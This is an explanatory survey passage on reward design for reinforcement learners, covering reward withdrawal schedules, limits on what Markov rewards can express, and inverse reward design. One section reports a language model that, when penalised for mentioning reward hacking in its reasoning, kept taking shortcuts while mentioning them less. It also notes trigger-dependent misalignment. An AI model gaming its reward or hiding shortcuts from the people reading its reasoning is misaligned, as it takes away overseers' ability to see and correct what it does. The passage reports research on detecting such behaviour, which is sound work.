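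The main difficulty is deciding when to withdraw the reward. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) points out that ξ should reach zero early enough for the learner to recover if the advice was misleading. In Fish-or-Bait, withdrawing the wrong reward halfway through 50,000 steps would probably be too late, because the learner would have 25,000 steps left, and a new learner with the objective reward needs a lifetime of about 40,000 steps before fishing is worthwhile. *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds that with a fixed schedule, the learner follows bad advice for too long and sometimes doesn't follow good advice for long enough.

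How quickly an initial reward is withdrawn may also matter. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) trains robots on a simple reward before moving them to the full one, and compares an instant switch with two gradual ones. Its hypothesis is that a sudden switch can shift the learner's action values and destabilise its policy, but that this effect is smaller when the full reward includes the simple one.

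Recent tests give little evidence that carefully scheduling a bonus works better than keeping a small one permanently. *PhysEDA* reduces the shaping weight from 1 to 0 over 200 rounds of training, but in shorter runs of 100 rounds, this was no better than a small constant weight. In *Optimistic Policy Regularization*, a constant bonus did about as well as a fading one in a test with one random seed. A permanent bonus is still risky because it can change a policy's return by up to the bonus's largest value divided by 1 − γ. For a bonus of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, that is 1, as much as the reward for reaching a typical goal.

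### Redesigning the reward as the learner improves

The designer can keep adjusting the reward in response to the learner's behavior, as Devidze and colleagues' adaptive teacher does, instead of removing it on a schedule. Their tests varied the learners' starting mistakes but not the learning algorithm, so they don't show how well the method would work for learners that use a different one.

A designer who doesn't know a good policy could instead restart Sorg's or Zheng and colleagues' gradient method for each new learner, as long as the learner sometimes reaches the goal.

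## Can one reward both teach quickly and state what the designer wants?

A reward tuned to one learner can mislead other people about what its designer wants. The penalties for thirst in Hungry-Thirsty and for fish in Fish-or-Bait both do this. Researchers disagree about how much this matters, partly because they disagree about what a reward is for.

### A goal or a setting

Sutton and Barto, in *Reinforcement Learning*, the field's standard textbook, advise that a goal should specify what the designer wants to achieve, not how to achieve it. By this rule, a designer should not reward a chess program for taking queens, which is only a means of winning. The rule also makes agents easier to compare. Mathewson points out that researchers can measure many agents against a single reward if it belongs to the environment, but not if each agent has its own.

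In the same textbook, however, Sutton and Barto write, in a passage that Mathewson quotes, that success depends both on how well the reward frames the designer's goal and on how well it "assesses progress in reaching that goal". A reward of 1 for winning at chess frames the goal exactly but doesn't assess progress until the game ends.

Sorg and Singh instead treat the reward the agent trains on as one of the agent's settings, like its learning rate, and express the goal in a separate function that scores the agent's history. Sorg adds that this scoring function can depend on things the agent can't observe. For example, the designer of a cleaning robot could subtract points for dirt behind the sofa, even if the robot can't sense it.

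For an unbounded agent, the same reward can satisfy both views, since no other reward does better than the objective reward. For a bounded agent, following the textbook's rule can hurt performance, as it did in Fish-or-Bait at long horizons. But the rule also gives some protection, because an agent can collect a reward for winning only if it wins. If taking queens were rewarded instead, a more capable learner might find a way to keep taking them without winning.

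### Tasks that no reward can express

The textbook's rule assumes that some reward captures what the designer wants. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this assumption in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagine a designer, Alice, who first decides what the task is and then looks for a reward that conveys it to a learner, Bob. They take from Sorg the distinction between a reward that defines a task and "bread crumbs" that help an agent learn it. Their theorems cover only how well a reward can define a task, not how fast Bob learns it.

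A *Markov reward* depends on the current state and action, and perhaps the next state, but not on anything earlier. In a simple example, Alice wants Bob to choose north, south, east or west on a grid and always go that way. If Bob's state is just the cell he is in, no Markov reward makes the four policies that do this better than all others. His cell doesn't show which way he has been going, so the reward can't depend on whether he has turned.

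Abel and colleagues also describe a task with two states and two actions, in which Bob must take a different action in each state. Suppose he walks through two rooms, each with a red and a blue button, and Alice wants him to press red in one and blue in the other, in either order. Write R₁ and B₁ for the rewards in the first room, and R₂ and B₂ for those in the second, already discounted. If both acceptable choices earn the highest possible return, M, then

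(R₁ + B₂) + (B₁ + R₂) = 2M

The same four numbers also add up to the return for pressing red twice plus the return for pressing blue twice. Neither return can be more than M, so both must equal M. Any reward that makes both acceptable choices optimal therefore makes the two unacceptable ones optimal too.

The difficulty disappears if Bob's state also records which button he pressed first. Abel, Dabney and colleagues suggest in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)* that when a designer can't find a suitable reward, the state may leave out something important. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) also stresses that the counterexamples define preferences in terms of a given state space. One requires the reward to rank two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches, which matters less in practice than pressing the wrong button. Another solution is to use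 several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a list of Markov rewards that characterises it.

Inexpressible tasks also occur outside carefully built examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in tiny worlds, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all the settings they tried, some sets had no suitable reward, and these sets were more common when their policies differed more from one another.

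When a suitable reward exists, a linear program can find it in polynomial time. The program maximises the difference in value between the acceptable policies and their closest rivals, much as Sowerby and colleagues maximised the action gap. Abel and colleagues found that, on a small grid with a goal and a fire, a Q-learner learned an acceptable policy sooner with such a reward than with the usual +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire. The usual reward also favoured slightly different behaviour, so the comparison doesn't isolate learning speed. Still, it suggests that one reward can both teach quickly and express what the designer wants, if the designer knows the world completely and can list the acceptable policies.

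A designer might want the reward to use only a few distinct values, to make it easier for people to read. Abel and colleagues show that a version of the reward-design problem with a finite set of reward values is NP-hard. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. This limit applies even if the designer doesn't care about learning speed.

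Sorg's separate scoring function avoids these limits because it scores whole histories. To evaluate Bob on the grid, it only has to check whether he ever turned. But a learner that trains on a Markov reward needs another way to learn that turning is wrong.

### Working back from the reward to the goal

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts with a reward that a designer has already written and infers what the designer probably wanted. In effect, this is the reverse of the optimal rewards problem. The paper assumes that the designer chose the reward because it led to good behaviour in the training environment, so the reward is good evidence of what the designer wants there, but weaker evidence of what they would want in a different environment.

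They express this as a probability:

P(r̃ | r*, M̃) ∝ exp( β E[ r*(ξ) ] ), where ξ ~ π(r̃, M̃)

Here r̃ is the designed reward, r* is the objective reward, and M̃ is the training environment. The learner model π predicts the run ξ that the learner would produce if it trained on r̃. The expected value is how good that run would be under r*. β measures how well the designer chooses. At β = 0, the designer picks a reward at random, and as β grows, the designer becomes almost certain to pick the best one.

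Bayes' rule then turns the formula around:

P(r* | r̃, M̃) ∝ P(r̃ | r*, M̃) P(r*)

To use it, an observer has to compare the chosen reward with every reward the designer could have written instead, which means predicting the learner's behaviour under each. This is usually too much work, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One uses a random sample of alternative rewards. The other treats the designed reward as if the designer had demonstrated good behaviour β times in the training environment.

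Their main example is a robot that has to reach a target. Its designer prefers dirt paths to grass and sets the reward accordingly, but she tests the robot only on maps without lava and never thinks to penalise lava. The reward is a weighted sum of terrain features. In training, the robot spends no time on lava whatever its reward, so the lava weight is always multiplied by zero. The formula then gives the designed reward the same probability whether the designer hates lava, likes it or doesn't care, so the observer learns something about her view of grass but can't infer her view of lava.

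A robot that takes its reward literally drives through lava when that route is shorter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot sample objective rewards that fit the evidence and choose the route with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. Some of the sampled rewards penalise lava heavily, so the robot goes around it.

They tested this on simulated maps that were 5% lava and counted the runs in which the robot touched lava. In one version, the robot had a separate feature for each terrain. In a harder version, it received 50 noisy numbers for each cell and had no feature for lava. The robots that treated the reward as evidence entered lava less often than those that took it literally. All the robots did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that sorted every cell into dirt, grass or target, because it can mistake lava for a target.

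The same method helped when the robot had two sensors that always agreed during training. On the test maps, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. A robot that took its reward literally might head for the lava, while one that allowed for other possible goals preferred a target that both sensors recognised.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this caution would also make their robot avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. The method can succeed only if the observer's set of possible goals includes something close to the real one, and it assumes that designers make mistakes in a simple, random way. The experiments used simulated designers, so they don't show how well the formula describes the mistakes people make.

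The critical part of the formula for rewards designed to teach is π, the model of the learner. Singh and Sorg study agents that can't fully maximise their reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues study designers who make mistakes, and they model the robot as a nearly perfect planner. Their version therefore doesn't account for reward terms that only make up for the learner's limits.

### Two observers of a thirst penalty

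Suppose an observer sees that an animal's reward in Hungry-Thirsty includes a small thirst penalty. The designer may want only meals, counting each as 1 point, or may also want the animal to be comfortable, subtracting 0.1 for every thirsty step. The observer initially considers both equally likely, sets β to 1, and assumes the designer chose between no penalty, a small one and a large one.

The table gives made-up results for 100 steps:

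| Thirst penalty | Unbounded learner: meals | Unbounded learner: thirsty steps | Bounded learner: meals | Bounded learner: thirsty steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 50 | 2 | 80 |
| Small | 9 | 30 | 8 | 40 |
| Large | 6 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

An observer who assumes that the learner is unbounded sees no reason for a designer who wants only meals to add a penalty. The three options would give this designer 10, 9 and 6 points, so the chance of choosing the small penalty is

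e⁹ / (e¹⁰ + e⁹ + e⁶) ≈ 0.27

A designer who also cares about comfort would get 5, 6 and 5 points, and would choose the small penalty with probability about 0.58. The observer therefore concludes with 68% confidence that the designer cares about thirst.

An observer who knows that the learner is bounded, and sees the small penalty, is instead 77% confident that the designer wants only meals. With this learner, the three options are worth 2, 8 and 6 points to a designer who wants only meals, so that designer would choose the small penalty with probability 0.88. The options are worth −6, 4 and 5 points to a designer who cares about comfort, so that designer would probably choose the large penalty, and would choose the small one with a probability of only 0.27.

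Greater trust in the designer makes the disagreement worse. With β = 3, each observer is about 95% confident in a different answer. The first observer's mistake is about the learner, so assuming that the designer chose carefully doesn't correct it.

Inverse reward design can therefore recover the goal behind a teaching reward, but only if the observer has a good model of the learner. The model may have to be quite detailed, since Booth and colleagues found that changing a Q-learner's discount factor almost completely reorders the rewards from best to worst. The calculation can also be large. In Fish-or-Bait, the observer would have to train the learner on each of Sorg's candidate rewards. But after recording how many worms and fish the learner ate under each one, the observer could quickly test any guess about how much the designer values each food, without retraining the learner.

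### What a penalty teaches a language model

A learner can also respond to a reward in a way the designer didn't expect. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for *reward hacking* to a model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as the designer intended.

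*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

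These percentages measure different things, so they can be combined only roughly. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there would be 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number of silent ones would rise from 11 to 46, and the number mentioned would fall from 89 to 80. The model would still be taking shortcuts but leaving more of them unmentioned.

A penalty can have this effect even in a simple case. Suppose a passing answer earns 1, an honest attempt passes 40% of the time, and a shortcut always passes. The designer subtracts 0.7 whenever the reasoning mentions a shortcut. An honest attempt then earns 0.4 on average, a shortcut mentioned in the reasoning earns 0.3, and an unmentioned shortcut earns 1. Someone who read this reward would rightly conclude that the designer dislikes shortcuts, but the learner earns most by taking them without mentioning them.

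Google's evidence comes from one small run that wasn't part of any production model. In a similar run after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that pressure on the reasoning itself caused the drop. Dragan and Popa use the episode to illustrate why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Such a penalty can make the reasoning less informative to developers, who read it to find out what a model is doing.

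Researchers are also trying to predict such effects. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The framework could help a developer identify which part of a reward encourages unwanted behaviour.

Instructions given during training can also affect what a model learns. In *inoculation prompting*, developers tell a language model to show an unwanted trait during training so that it shows less of that trait later, when nobody asks for it. For example, they might tell the model that exploiting a faulty test is allowed in this exercise. They hope the model will then connect the behaviour with the instruction and not adopt it more generally.

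*Conditional misalignment* (2026), which cites this research, studies *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it misbehave in unrelated situations. It warns that common remedies can leave misbehaviour that appears only when the context contains certain triggers. A model might then pass ordinary tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training.

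### Keeping the two jobs apart

The most direct solution is to keep Sorg's two functions, one for training and one for evaluation. People can then read the designer's goal from the evaluation function instead of guessing it from the reward. But the learner still pursues only the designed reward. If its world changes after the last evaluation, as when Metoyer added an action that reset the agent's needs, the evaluation function won't correct the learner's behaviour.

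This solution also requires a good evaluation function, which is hard to write for a language model's answers. To catch rewards that exploit errors in this function, the designer can test the search's final results with a second function that the search never used, but must then build and run both.

Potential-based shaping lets one reward both teach quickly and state what the designer wants, because it doesn't change which behaviour is best. An observer who wrongly assumes the learner is unbounded still works out the best behaviour, even on a new map. The thirst penalty misled the observer because it isn't potential-based and so can change which behaviour is best.

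The best reward for a bounded learner may change which policy is optimal, as in Sorg's Marble Maze. Even a correct shaped reward may be hard to understand.

A designer who needs a reward that isn't invariant can explain the reward in a written note. In Fish-or-Bait, the note could state that a fish is worth 25 worms and that the penalty for fish is meant only for learners with fewer than 26,000 steps. Anyone training a learner for longer would then know to replace the reward. The note takes little effort to write, but it doesn't affect a learner that trains only on numbers, and it becomes misleading if someone changes the reward without updating the note.

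Words can also be ambiguous. Abel and colleagues note that a reward may fail to convey a task described in natural language, because rewards and language work at different levels of abstraction. An instruction to push a package, for example, can leave open which part of the body to use, and Lee and colleagues' humanoid robot pushed one with its chest.

The designer can also build the distinction into the learner, as PIES does by keeping the adviser's reward in a separate table. The learner then has to store and update two tables, and the designer has to decide when to withdraw the advice. The method also needs an objective reward that the learner can receive during training, so it can't help if the designer can score only complete runs.

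Hadfield-Menell and colleagues go further and have the robot treat its entire reward as evidence about the goal. This protects the robot in unfamiliar places, but requires a lot of computation and can make the robot too cautious. They expect robots will need to ask their designers follow-up questions. A robot that had never seen lava could ask about it before choosing a route, though the designer would have to be available to answer.
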